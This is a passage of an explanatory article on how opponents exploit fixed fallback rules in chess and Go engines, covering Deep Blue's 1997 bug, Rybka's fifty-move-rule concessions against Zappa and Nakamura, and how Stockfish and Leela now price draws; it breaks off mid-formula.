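# Exploiting fixed fallback rules in game-playing programs and learned agents

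## What a fallback rule is and how game programs choose moves

A game-playing program chooses most of its moves by looking ahead, scoring the positions it reaches and playing the move that leads to the best score. Its programmers also write fallback rules for situations this calculation handles badly. A fallback rule is a hand-written instruction or number that decides or influences the program's choice when a stated condition, called the trigger, holds. Such rules can set what to play when time runs out, how much a draw is worth or when to pass. An opponent who knows or discovers a rule can sometimes trigger it deliberately and profit from the response. Players and researchers have found ways to do this in chess, Go and poker.

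### Deep Blue's 44th move

Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, made a famous move that looks as if such a rule produced it, but the move had nothing to do with the opponent. On 3 May 1997, Deep Blue played the first game of a match in New York against Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion. Kasparov had a winning position. On its 44th move, Deep Blue put a rook on d1, which was so bad that its team resigned after Kasparov's reply.

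Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, explained the move to the statistician Nate Silver for Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), and again to the radio producer Stephanie Foo. In Foo's *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (2014), Campbell says the program had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but a bug made it switch "at the last second" to a random move.

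The bug is well established. Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the designers, describes it in his book *Behind Deep Blue*, and a member of a computer-chess forum quoted the relevant pages in a thread on the subject. According to Hsu, the program's search had settled on moving the rook to f5. The bug involved the handling of time control, and it had already made Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version of the machine, give away a pawn for no reason in a training game against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. Joe Hoane, the team's third member, fixed it on the night after Kasparov's win. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt first called the claim of a random move nonsense, but he withdrew the objection after seeing the quotations. He had read Hsu's book in manuscript and forgotten the passage.

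The retellings disagree about what triggered the bug. Coldewey, drawing on Silver's book, writes in *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* that Deep Blue picked a move at random when cornered. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (2017) describes a glitch that kept the machine from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, and TIME reports that it had too many options and no clear preference. Hsu's remark about time control deserves more weight because he helped build the machine, though he was talking about the training game. The accounts also don't establish whether someone wrote an instruction to play any legal move when no chosen move was available, or whether faulty code had that effect. Such an instruction would be a fallback rule in the plainest sense, but even if the behaviour was accidental, it worked the same way, because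 a certain condition made the program replace the move its search had chosen with one picked without regard to the position.

Silver also claims that the move unsettled Kasparov and so helped decide the match, but this claim is much weaker. Campbell offered it to Foo as a theory, and Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov thought the idea ridiculous. Boyd (2015) writes that the move clearly had an impact on Kasparov, which is more than the evidence supports.

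### Evaluation and look-ahead search

To see where a fallback rule can enter, one has to know how the ordinary choice comes about. A classical chess program has two parts. The evaluation function turns a position into a number, positive if the side to move stands better. The search tries out moves, replies and replies to the replies, and applies the evaluation at the end of each line. Write E(p) for the evaluation of position p, and V(p, d) for its value after a search d moves deep, counting each side's move separately. Then:

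V(p, 0) = E(p)

V(p, d) = the largest value of −V(q, d − 1), over all positions q that one legal move can reach from p

The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other. A standard shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, skips lines of play that cannot change the answer.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a chess machine that scored a position essentially by adding up the values of the patterns its chips found there. The chips could recognise about 8,000 patterns, from a particular piece on a particular square to the safety of a king. In the 1997 match the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches. In three minutes it could examine every sequence to a depth of about 12 single moves, and it followed forcing lines further, to as many as 40 in some positions.

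Such programs search one level deep, then two, then three, and keep the best move found so far. Hyatt posted Deep Blue's log for move 37 of the second game, which shows this process. At levels 9 and 10, the program ranked a queen move to b6 first, with scores of 53 and 55. At level 11, that move's score dropped to 32, and a bishop move to e4 replaced it with a score of 37. Time ran out during level 12, and Deep Blue played the bishop move. The log shows a normal search switching moves, though Kasparov suspected human help.

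The log also contains a fallback rule that worked. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell explains that Deep Blue gave each move an allotment of time, extended it if things were going wrong, and had a final cutoff it could not exceed. When the clock stops a search midway, the program needs a rule for what to play, and the sensible rule is to play the best move found so far. In game 1 the search had found such a move, but the machine played a different one. Given Hsu's remark, it is a fair guess that the bug was in how the search and the clock interacted.

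### Draws in chess

Chess has several kinds of draw, and two of them depend on the history of the game as well as the current position. If the same position occurs three times, with the same player to move and the same moves available, a player may claim a draw. A player may also claim a draw when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The fifty-move counter tracks progress towards that limit, and any capture or pawn move resets it to zero.

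When a search reaches a draw, it must assign a value called the draw score, which is usually zero. Deep Blue also used zero, but according to Campbell and colleagues, each of its scores had a second part that broke ties. For a repetition, this part was the number of moves until the repetition would occur, positive if the machine was trying to draw and negative if it was trying to avoid a draw.

Because the formula above maximises the score and a draw counts as zero, a program that scores its position at +0.3 will refuse a draw, and at −0.3 it will accept one. This is sound only if the score reflects a real advantage. In an interview with the Computer History Museum, Campbell gave the example of a rook and two pawns against a rook and one pawn, all on the same side of the board. Grandmasters know this ending is a draw, but Deep Blue would have scored the extra pawn as an advantage, refused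 every offer, and played on until the fifty-move rule ended the game. The team therefore arranged before the match that humans would handle draw offers. A count of material can also mislead in a fortress, a position where the side with less material has a defence that cannot be broken down, because it can show an advantage that cannot be turned into a win.

The fifty-move limit is also hard for a search to reach. Fifty moves by each side make a hundred single moves, and even Deep Blue's longest lines covered only 40, so for most of the count a program's scores don't reflect the coming draw. Once the search reaches the draw, the program has only a few moves left to choose between a score of zero and whatever else it can find. The chess program Rybka lost games in 2007 and 2008 because of such choices.

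### Networks, self-play and the rules of Go

Many newer programs learn what Deep Blue's designers wrote by hand. In the design that DeepMind's AlphaZero made standard in 2017, a neural network has two outputs. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and the value network estimates the result of the game from the current position. A tree search then spends a fixed budget of visits, the number of positions it examines before moving. At each step down the tree it follows the move with the highest total of

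Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far behind the move, P is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the present position, n is the number of those that went to this move, and c is a constant that the programmers set. A move with few visits and a high P gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the visits accumulate. When the budget is spent, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. Playing "with no search" means skipping all this and taking the move straight from the policy.

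The network learns through self-play. The program plays many games against itself, and after each batch the training code adjusts the value network towards the actual results and the policy towards the moves the search visited most. No human tells the network which moves are good. But the network learns only about positions that arise in self-play, and an opponent that plays differently can lead it into other positions.

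In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid or passing, and they capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Under area scoring, each side counts its stones on the board and the empty points it has surrounded. Human players first agree which stones are dead, meaning certain to be captured if play continued, and remove them. Software often uses a stricter version, the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone still on the board as alive. Under these rules, a player who is far ahead can lose by passing before capturing a few dead enemy stones, because the empty points around those stones no longer count as the player's territory. The Go program KataGo has lost games this way.

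Whether a pass is safe depends on the status of the groups on the board. A group is pass-alive if the opponent cannot capture it even if its owner always passes. In a seki, opposing groups live side by side and whichever player moves there first loses stones, so neither player benefits from moving there.

### Three sources of the same behaviour

Suppose a chess program, in game after game, avoids repeating moves and goes on to lose from a level position. Someone watching the board could not tell which of three quite different causes was responsible.

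The program may contain an explicit override, an instruction that replaces the move the search chose with another. Overrides usually act after the search, as the rule for an expired clock does. They can also sit outside the agent in the harness, the software that checks its moves, keeps time, limits the length of games and declares results. A harness that replaces an illegal move with a random legal one overrides the agent. The people who answered draw offers for Deep Blue were, in effect, overriding it too.

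A program may also refuse a repetition without any instruction to do so, because of a fixed number such as a draw score set below zero. The search then works as designed and avoids the draw because another move scores higher. Such numbers are part of the evaluation or the search, and their effects are harder to foresee than those of an override because they enter every comparison the program makes. Deep Thought 2, a predecessor of Deep Blue, had hardware that could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, a feature that makes draws much more likely. Campbell and colleagues recall patching the evaluation in software, which slowed the machine and "created numerous search anomalies" where hardware and software met.

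Finally, the refusal may be a habit that the program acquired in training, spread over millions of the network's weights rather than set by a line of code or a single number. It may still come from something a person wrote, because the training environment also has rules for how to score a finished game, how long a game may last, and when to stop one that looks decided. If the environment ends every lopsided game early, the network gets little practice in playing such games to the end.

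The distinction matters most when a programmer tries to fix the fallback. They can delete an override or change a number, but changing a number will also alter play in positions that were never a problem. A habit has to be trained away, and it is hard to check that it is gone.

### When a rule becomes an exploit

Most fallback rules do no harm, and many are necessary. A rule is open to an exploit when it meets two conditions. The opponent must be able to bring the trigger about by legal play, and the response must cost the agent more than having no rule would. In symbols, let A be the agent with the rule, B the same agent without it, and s a legal way of playing that leads to the trigger. If U is the average result, the rule is exploitable when

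U(A against s) < U(B against s)

for some such s. This is narrower than what game theorists call exploitability, which measures how much a best-responding opponent gains against the whole agent beyond the game's fair value. An agent can be highly exploitable with no fallback rule in it anywhere.

The definition includes a comparison with B because the alternative to a crude rule is sometimes worse. A chess program with no instruction for an expired clock forfeits the game, so even a random legal move may be an improvement. A tester can easily make the comparison for an override by switching it off and replaying the same games. A learned habit can't be switched off, so the tester has to compare the agent with a retrained copy, or its moves with those found by a deeper search.

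Deep Blue's rook move fails the first condition of the test because Kasparov did not know of the bug and did nothing to trigger it. The move barely meets the second, since Campbell says any expert in the audience could tell that the machine was going to lose anyway. The same bug lost Deep Blue Jr. a pawn in a promising position against Christiansen, but the program still won that two-game match 1.5 to 0.5. If the bug had survived, an opponent who understood it might have tried to set problems that kept the search running up to its time limit, which would have been legal.

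## Rybka's losses to the fifty-move rule, 2007 and 2008

Rybka, a chess program by the international master Vasik Rajlich, topped the computer rating lists in 2007. That September it lost a match game from a position in which its operator had offered a draw, and in 2008 it lost a three-minute game to a human grandmaster. In both games the position was blocked, the fifty-move counter was running towards a draw, and Rybka gave something up to keep the game going. Its opponents were waiting for this response, unlike Kasparov against Deep Blue.

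### The price of avoiding a draw

Chess programs usually express scores in pawns, so +1 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Suppose a program's search gives the current position a score of v, the draw score is d, and the fifty-move counter is almost full. If the program keeps making quiet moves, the game ends in a draw, which is worth d. It can also reset the counter with a capture or a pawn move. If the cheapest reset costs material worth p, the search scores that choice at about v − p. The search takes the larger number, so the program gives up the material whenever

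v − p > d

If v = 1.5, p = 1 and d = 0, the reset scores 0.5 and the draw scores 0, so the program gives away a pawn. If every reset required giving up at least two pawns, the best one would score −0.5, and the program would let the draw happen. The sacrifice follows from the fixed number d, without any override. A contempt setting puts d below zero, so the program will give up more material to avoid a draw.

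p is often zero, because a program with a safe pawn move available can reset the counter and play on for another fifty moves. An opponent who hopes to profit therefore needs a position where the program has no safe way left to reset the counter. Blocked positions suit this well because most of their pawns can't move.

The program also scores moving back and forth for ten moves and then giving up the pawn about the same as giving it up at once. It therefore tends to give up the pawn late, shortly before the fifty-move limit.

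If the evaluation is consistent, the program's concessions add up to less than v − d, so in theory it can't lose the game this way. The program in the example starts at +1.5 and scores its position at +0.5 after giving up one pawn. When the counter nears its limit again, giving up a second pawn would take the score to −0.5, so the program accepts the draw.

That reasoning fails if v is wrong, and in a fortress v is wrong by definition, because the true value of the position is 0 however large v may be. No move can improve on 0 against correct defence, so giving up the pawn at best keeps the draw. At worst, the missing pawn or the line opened by its departure gives the defender winning chances, and the true value becomes negative. Overrating a fortress is harmless until the counter is nearly full, since the program shuffles its pieces and draws anyway. As the fifty-move limit approaches, the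 same error can lead it to give up the pawn and lose.

The rule still has something to be said for it. Count a win as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Among all the positions where the rule comes into play, let f be the share in which the advantage is real and the program still wins after the concession. In the rest, let the concession lose with probability ℓ and otherwise draw. The rule then gains ½f on average and costs ½(1 − f)ℓ, so it pays when

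f > (1 − f)ℓ

If one concession in five loses in the second group (ℓ = 0.2), the rule helps on average as long as more than a sixth of the advantages are real, which may well be true against ordinary opponents. But a nearly full counter is evidence of a fortress, since the program has already played more than forty moves without making progress. This makes f lower than in a typical position with the same score. More seriously, an opponent who knows about the rule can steer for fortresses and bring f close to zero.

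### Zappa against Rybka, Mexico City

Zappa, a chess program by Anthony Cozzie, finished a point behind Rybka at the World Computer Chess Championship in Amsterdam. Three months later, the two met in a ten-game match in Mexico City on 20–27 September 2007. According to Newborn (2011), in *2007*, the prize was $10,000 and each side had 60 minutes per game plus 20 seconds per move. The organisers had trouble bringing computers into Mexico, so both programs ran remotely, each on an eight-core Intel Xeon machine at 2.66 GHz. Because the hardware was equal and the time control fairly slow, neither a weak computer nor a severe shortage of time obviously explains what followed.

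Rybka had White in game 4, on 22 September, with the match level at 1½–1½. Early exchanges left it with a queen and five pawns against two rooks, a bishop and one pawn. By the usual piece values (queen 9, rook 5, bishop 3, pawn 1), each side had 14 points. But no enemy pawn could block or capture three of Rybka's pawns on their way to promotion, and Rybka evaluated the position as in its favour. Zappa's pieces held the pawns back, and neither side made progress.

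The journalist Peter Doggers, who was at the board talking to the operators and the arbiter, gives the best account of what came next. In *What a way to win*, he reports that Rybka's operator offered a draw around move 100 and Zappa's operator declined. This surprised Doggers because Zappa had a solid fortress but no winning chances, so he asked Zappa's operator why. The operator explained that the fifty-move limit was getting close. Rybka took account of the rule and scored its position above zero, so it would give up a pawn to avoid the draw, and Zappa would gain that pawn just by playing on.

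The operator was Erdogan Günes, who had also prepared Zappa's opening moves. Chessprogramming wiki's *Zappa versus Rybka 2007* gives a less precise account, in which Günes "smelled a weakness" and insisted on playing on, and Rybka gave up one pawn near the fifty-move limit and two more later. The refusal looks less like a hunch in Doggers's version, because a bystander heard Günes name the trigger, the response and the reason for it before Rybka reached the limit.

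Rybka's team offered a draw, so it evidently thought the position was drawn, but the program's own score did not indicate a draw. This could have caused trouble even if Günes had accepted, because the arbiter, David Levy, had to approve any draw. Doggers writes that one of Levy's tasks was to check that both programs, and not just their operators, evaluated the game as drawn.

### The counter in game 4

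Readers can check the story against the moves of the game. The game score on the Chessprogramming wiki matches a second copy in Kingscrusher's *Amazing Game*, published with a video on the game. The table tracks the fifty-move counter through the game, counting single moves by either side, so a draw is due at 100.

| Move | Event | Counter just before | Pawns left, Rybka–Zappa |
|---|---|---|---|
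| 60 | Rybka advances a pawn to f5 | 7 | 5–1 |
| about 100 | Rybka's operator offers a draw | about 80 | 5–1 |
| 109 | Rybka advances a pawn to h6 and a rook takes it | 97 | 4–1 |
| 120–121 | Rybka advances a pawn to f6, takes the pawn on d6 and loses the one on f6 | 20 | 3–0 |
| 122 | Zappa takes the pawn on b6 | 1 | 2–0 |
| 142 | Rybka advances a pawn to d7 and a bishop takes it | 23 | 1–0 |
| 152 | Zappa takes Rybka's last pawn, on e6 | 10 | 0–0 |

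The first concession fits Günes's prediction closely. From Rybka's 60th move to its 109th, neither side captured anything or moved a pawn. At move 109 the counter stood at 97. Three more quiet moves would have completed it, and the last of these would have been Rybka's 110th.

By then, Rybka could no longer reset the fifty-move count without exposing a pawn to capture. It had no captures of its own, and a rook blocked its f-pawn, a bishop its b-pawn, and Zappa's only pawn its d-pawn. Only the e-pawn and the h-pawn could move, and Zappa could take either one if it did, so p was about one pawn. With d presumably about zero, Rybka's score was evidently high enough for v − p to exceed d. Rybka pushed the h-pawn, and Zappa took it.

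The other losses need a different explanation. When Rybka pushed its f-pawn on move 120, the counter stood at only 20, so a draw under the rule was still forty moves away. Rybka had an ordinary tactical reason for the push. The pawn on f6 stopped the rook on h6 from guarding the pawn on d6, which Rybka's queen took a move later. But Zappa then took the pawns on f6 and b6 in successive moves, leaving Rybka with a queen and two pawns against two rooks and a bishop. Rybka had lost both pawns by move 152 and lost its queen on move 178, and Zappa gave checkmate on move 180.

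The wiki's summary gives the right number of pawns but can mislead about the cause, because the fifty-move rule accounts for only one of the three. The advance on move 120 is better explained by the same overoptimistic evaluation or by a miscalculation, and a program that treated draws differently might have made the same mistake.

Even so, the first pawn decided the result in one sense, because the game would have been drawn before move 120 if Rybka had made quiet moves on moves 109 and 110. Under the earlier test for an exploit, a version of Rybka that let the counter run out would have scored half a point against the same waiting play, while the real one scored nothing. Günes brought about the trigger legally, just by declining a draw and letting his program keep moving its pieces back and forth.

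One spectator's account suggests that Rybka's positive score was justified at first. In the forum thread *Game 4 Rybka vs Zappa*, PauloSoare wrote at the time that Rybka had first had chances to win, then chances to draw, and had lost in the end. This is only one opinion, but it is compatible with the fortress that Doggers describes. An evaluation can correctly show an advantage at move 40 and still show it at move 100, after the advantage has disappeared, because the material and the pawns haven't changed.

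Zappa won the match 5½–4½. Its team attributed the victory mainly to Zappa being slightly stronger than Rybka on eight-core machines, and Zappa did win two other games. But if game 4 had been drawn and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 5–5. Before the final game, Polgar reported in *one last chance for rybka* that the teams would split the $10,000 if they tied. By that account, the refused draw earned Zappa's team an extra $5,000.

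### Blocked positions against engines

Strong players were already using blocked positions against computers, mostly to salvage a draw. On his chess blog, Mackenzie discusses a reader's report about Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster who played on the Internet Chess Club as Smallville. In bullet chess, where a player has about a minute for the whole game, Nakamura would give up material to block the position, then draw under the fifty-move rule while a piece or two behind.

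The draws were worth having because of the ratings. The computer had a rating of about 3600 and Nakamura about 3300. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 300 points below the opponent has an expected score of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(300/400)) ≈ 0.15

per game. A draw brings 0.5, so each one raised Nakamura's rating. He didn't need the program to make a concession at all.

The concession can be harmless, as it was in a game Mackenzie played in 2004 against Fritz 7, a commercial program that he had set to a reduced strength of 2400, with ten minutes for 40 moves. He blundered and twice lost a rook for a bishop or a knight. Fritz failed to open lines for its rooks, and by move 45 the board was completely blocked. After 49 aimless moves, the program pushed a pawn to b3 on move 94, which restarted the count. It pushed another pawn to d5 on move 142, and the game was drawn on move 192.

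The timing looks much like Rybka's. Both pawn moves came just before the limit, as expected from the inequality. But neither gave Mackenzie a way to attack, so the resets only made the game longer. An opponent can exploit a program's reluctance to draw only if the reset weakens the program's position and the opponent can take advantage of that weakness.

More thinking time does not necessarily correct the misjudgement. Mackenzie later gave a position from the same game to Fritz 9 at full strength, and after fifteen minutes it still scored White at +2.6. With draws scored as zero, a program with that evaluation would give up as much as two pawns to avoid a draw. Mackenzie says a human needs fifteen seconds to see that White cannot open lines. That judgement is a little less secure because, as he added in a postscript, White could try to break through on the queenside by sacrificing a rook.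 He thought Black could hold, but he needed a good deal of analysis to reach that view.

Mackenzie suggested that programmers could write a routine to detect blockades, so that a program with extra material would avoid them. But he noted that many positions are almost but not completely blocked, so someone would have to decide when the routine should take effect. The routine would be another fallback rule with its own trigger, and an opponent could aim for positions that it would narrowly misclassify.

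### Nakamura's 271-move win

In 2008 Nakamura beat Rybka, rather than just drawing, in a blitz game on the Internet Chess Club. Each player had three minutes, with no extra time per move. Copeland, who had watched contests of this kind live on the server, goes through the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*.

The game began with the Grob, a poor opening that Nakamura did not try to punish. He let Rybka gain space and advance its pawns until they were locked against his own and neither side could break through. Engines of the time tended to score extra space as an advantage, and Copeland concludes that space is easy to overvalue.

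Then Nakamura gave up both of his rooks for minor pieces. By the beginners' count, each exchange sacrifice loses two points, so together they should have raised Rybka's score by roughly four pawns. But a rook needs open lines to be useful, and this board had none, so the sacrifices hardly changed Nakamura's ability to defend. In terms of the inequality, he raised v a lot but barely changed the true value. The larger v is, the more material a program will give up to avoid a draw, and at +4 it would give up three pawns to avoid one.

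After that, Nakamura waited. Rybka had the extra material but no way through, and the move counter rose. Copeland writes that as the fifty-move draw approached, Rybka played a pawn break, a pawn advance that forces open a blocked position. It was the only way to avoid the draw, and Copeland calls it "already a serious error". The opened lines helped Nakamura, who had arranged his pieces in preparation. Rybka could still have set up a fortress of its own, but it was very short of time and missed the chance. Nakamura broke through, promoted mostly to bishops instead of queens once the win was secure, and gave checkmate on move 271.

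The time control contributed a good deal to Rybka's loss. Three minutes for 271 moves is about two-thirds of a second per move. Each quiet move made while the fifty-move counter advanced used some of that time, so Rybka had little left when the position opened and calculation mattered most. On Copeland's account, Rybka opened the position because of the draw score and then lost at least partly because it was short of time. With more time it might have found the fortress and drawn.

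Three-minute chess can't be the whole explanation, though, because Rybka made the same kind of concession in Mexico City with an hour on the clock and 20 seconds added per move. Fritz 9's unchanged score after fifteen minutes also suggests that short thinking time wasn't the only cause. A longer search mainly helps a program judge what happens after the position opens. It does much less to correct the score of a position in which nothing happens for fifty moves, because every line the search examines ends with the same material on the board.

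Repetition also helped Nakamura. Copeland, who warns that his memory is a little shaky, recalls that Nakamura and the grandmaster Alexander Rustemov first managed draws by closing the position, then found winning methods by trial and error. Rybka did not learn from its games, so a plan that nearly worked one evening would meet the same responses the next. The famous win is therefore the best result from an unknown number of attempts, and is weak evidence of how often the method succeeded. It does show that a player could rehearse the method, which is a serious weakness in a fixed program because each failed attempt uses up one blitz game and teaches the human something for the next.

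### Spotting the trigger and building it

Günes relied on the same inequality as Nakamura but had less to do. Zappa reached its fortress in the ordinary course of the game, and there is no sign that anyone planned it. Günes recognised how the counter would affect Rybka and turned down a draw. Declining carried little risk because, by Doggers's account, the fortress was reliable. If Rybka had let the counter run out, Zappa would still have drawn, about ten moves later.

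Nakamura had to create the conditions himself. He steered the opening towards a blocked board, sacrificed two exchanges to raise Rybka's score, and then defended with less material until the break came. If the blockade had failed, he would probably have lost because of the missing rooks. But he didn't have to wait for a suitable position, and he could try again whenever he liked.

Zappa and Nakamura also had different advantages after Rybka's concession. Zappa was a very strong program and could exploit Rybka's later errors without any special anti-computer skill. Nakamura relied on the clock and on having seen similar positions before. As far as the accounts show, the draw-avoiding move did not lose by force in either game. It made a loss possible in a position that had been safe, and Rybka lost after making further mistakes.

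Waiting also puts pressure on the defender, as Nakamura found in a later match against Stockfish, a stronger engine than Rybka, which he played with help from Rybka's analysis. According to Chess.com's report *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*, he seemed to have shut down every line of attack in the second game and may have been hoping that Stockfish would make a concession to avoid a fifty-move draw, as Rybka had. But Rybka's analysis suggested that Stockfish was preparing a breakthrough, with an advantage of nearly a pawn. On move 115 Nakamura advanced a pawn, which left too many holes around his king, and he resigned on move 147.

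## How chess engines price draws today

Rybka gave up a pawn to avoid a draw even though it presumably scored draws at zero. A contempt setting makes a program give up more than that to avoid one. Programmers introduced it because a draw score of zero suits a game between equals. Under the Elo formula, a program rated 200 points above its opponent should average about 0.76 points per game, so a draw from a level position is roughly a quarter of a point below its expected score.

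Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, dropped contempt in 2021 and now lowers its score as the fifty-move counter rises. Leela Chess Zero, another leading open-source engine, follows the AlphaZero design and keeps a more elaborate form of contempt for use against weaker opponents.

### What contempt adds to the inequality

Write c for the contempt in pawns, so that the draw score d is −c. The earlier condition for giving up material, v − p > d, becomes

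p < v + c

Suppose the program scores its position at v = 0.3, and resetting the counter requires giving up at least a pawn (p = 1). With c = 0, it accepts the draw. With c = 1, the limit rises to 1.3, so the program gives up the pawn and plays on in a position it scores at −0.7, which is worse than equal.

Contempt removes the theoretical limit that kept Rybka's concessions below its advantage. A program can make concessions until its score is almost −c, so it can lose a level game without misjudging anything. The opponent needs only a level, locked position, not one that the program overrates.

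HIARCS, a commercial chess program, lost such a game on 22 July 2007, two months before Rybka's loss to Zappa. It was facing Alaric, playing as TerraPi, in the last round of the World Computer Rapid Chess Championship on the Internet Chess Club, and needed a win to tie Rybka for first place. HIARCS's operator, Harvey Williamson, wrote afterwards that he had set contempt to one pawn once the position was blocked, and that this "obviously messed things up".

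The full game score, in a post by bob in *2007 World Computer Rapid Chess Championships*, supports him. After an exchange on move 99, neither side captured anything or moved a pawn for fifty moves. HIARCS completed that run on its 149th move, the hundredth single move in a row without a capture or pawn move, by moving the knight that guarded its pawn on a6. Alaric could then have claimed a draw, but it took the undefended pawn instead. It broke through on move 196 and gave checkmate on move 214.

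The setting made some sense for the tournament, since a draw would have left HIARCS in second place anyway. But giving up the pawn did nothing to open the position in HIARCS's favour. One forum member argued that HIARCS would have drawn with its old setting, which is likely, though nobody in the thread replayed the game to check. There is no sign that Alaric's team knew about the change, so this was an accident and not an exploit. The change also broke the rule against operators altering a program's settings during a game, as bob pointed out and Williamson came to accept.

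The opposite error is to value a draw too highly. At the 1990 World Microcomputer Chess Championship in Lyon, the French program Échec played the favourite, Richard Lang's Mephisto. Jean-Christophe Weill, one of Échec's programmers, recounts in Chessprogramming wiki's *Échec* that his team had found a bad bug in their other program and feared that Échec shared the faulty code. They were happy with a draw, so they set contempt, which here meant the draw score itself, to +4. Échec therefore valued a draw as highly as being four pawns ahead. Lang responded by setting Mephisto's contempt to −2.

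Mephisto then took a pawn it should have left alone and got into a losing position. Échec started repeating moves. Mephisto avoided the repetition until its score fell below −2, and then the programs drew. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor*, Échec's score in the final position was about +4 and its game was nearly won. Weill says a win would have brought Échec the title, but it finished second. His team had chosen the number for a game in which Échec was the weaker side, and the program kept using it after the position had turned in its favor.

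### Stockfish gives up contempt

Stockfish's first contempt setting worked like the one in the inequality. In October 2012, Costalba (2012) added code that gave a negative score to draws by repetition or the fifty-move rule, and described it as very crude and very basic. Eight days later, Costalba made contempt fade to zero towards the endgame, where it seemed to do harm.

The setting became prominent again in 2018. Nicolet (2018, *Dev Builds » 20180123-1326*) set the default to 20 centipawns, a fifth of a pawn, to keep Stockfish from simplifying too quickly when it was very slightly behind. Seventeen days later, Cardanobile (2018, *Dev Builds » 20180209-1807*) made the amount depend on the current score. That November, Vizvezdenec (2018, *Dev Builds » 20181119-0847*) raised the default from 21 to 24 centipawns. The stated policy was to top the rating lists by using the highest value that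 did not make Stockfish weaker against a copy with no contempt.

These values are much smaller than the one Williamson chose. With v = 0.3 and c = 0.24, a program will give up at most 0.54 to avoid a draw, so it keeps its pawn. Testing against a copy with no contempt probably helped keep the values low, because a program that gave up too much to avoid draws would lose some of those games.

In June 2021, *Dev Builds » 20210621-2058* (Nicolet, 2021) removed Stockfish's contempt option. Stockfish had by then adopted NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions, and the developers had tried hard but failed to make contempt work with it. They kept the part that depended on the current score and renamed it "trend".

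### Leela's assumed rating gap

Leela Chess Zero's network estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes a setting that rescales these probabilities to suit two players of different strength. The user enters a rating and a rating gap. Sadler's *Setting up WDL contempt for Leela in Nibbler* compares this to telling the program that its opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the moves that give the best winning chances.

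A simplified model, which is not Leela's code, shows how this differs from a fixed draw score. Let m be the advantage and s the sharpness of the position, and set

W = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((1 − m)/s)) and L = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((1 + m)/s))

for the chances of a win and a loss, with a draw taking the rest. Contempt adds something to m, say 0.3. In a level but sharp position (m = 0, s = 0.6), this raises the expected score from 0.50 to 0.57. In a level and nearly dead one (s = 0.2), it rises only to 0.51. An immediate draw is still worth 0.50, so the program has a good reason to avoid a draw in the sharp position and very little in the dead one. Williamson's setting charged a full pawn for a draw wherever it came. The gentler price depends on the network seeing that a position is dead, however. If it mistakes a fortress for a lively position, contempt raises the score there too.

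The setting also needs some search to have an effect. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) recommends searching at least 10,000 nodes (positions examined), because otherwise Leela may choose the usual lines from its policy network. Leela also has a separate draw score. For Armageddon games, in which a draw counts as a win for Black, the developers suggest a value of −1, the same as a loss, which is correct for White because a draw loses the game.

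The largest public trial of contempt has been in odds games, where Leela starts without one or more of its pieces. A program that starts a knight down will normally score its position as losing and any draw as an improvement. Kaufman recalls in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the project began when a Leela developer suggested that contempt would make the program play much better when giving odds. One list of settings in Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* has a contempt of 450 and a draw score of 0.

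McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost a series of blitz games 14–2 to an engine despite starting with an extra knight. Restrepo (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, quotes Kaufman on two further matches: Nakamura drew one at bullet speed with an extra queen and lost one at blitz, 9½–4½, with an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in its first 300 blitz games against strong titled players when it started without its queen and they started without a knight. The organisers then allowed a longer time limit.

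It is unclear how much of this comes from contempt, because the bots also use networks trained for odds play, which Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) credits with better results, and most of the games were fast. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that at rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in classical games with 90 minutes per player. A rating gap that is realistic in a three-minute game may therefore be far too large in a 90-minute one, and a program that assumes too large a gap will turn down draws it should take.

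### A score that shrinks with the counter

While Stockfish still used contempt, Nicolet (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20190915-2337*, made the endgame part of its score shrink as the fifty-move counter rose. He noted that this pulled the scores of fortresses towards a draw and made Stockfish "panic a little bit" in the middlegame when it made too many waiting moves.

The rule now applies to the whole evaluation. In a forum thread on the subject, syzygy (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, quotes the line of code as it stood in November 2025. If n is the counter in single moves, the score becomes

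v × (1 − n/212)

The score is unchanged at n = 0 and falls to about 53% of its original value at n = 100. Stockfish 19 has since come out, so the constant may have changed.

An earlier version divided by 100, so the score reached zero at the limit. Automated tuning, which tests values by playing games, changed the constant to 207, and later rounds left it close to that. In the same thread, the programmer Chris Whittington objected that the formula is wrong at n = 100, where the game is a draw and the score should be zero. syzygy replied that the engine plays better with the tuned number, though perhaps mostly because of its effect at low counts. The two agree that once the search is close enough to find the draw, it uses zero whatever the formula gives. The old inequality, p < v, therefore still holds for the last few moves before the limit.

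What the formula changes is the play before that point. A simple model shows how, though it is not a measurement of Stockfish. Suppose the evaluation at counter n is v(1 − n/N), and a concession costs p and resets the counter to zero. The program then compares v − p with v(1 − n/N), and the concession looks good when

p < v × n/N

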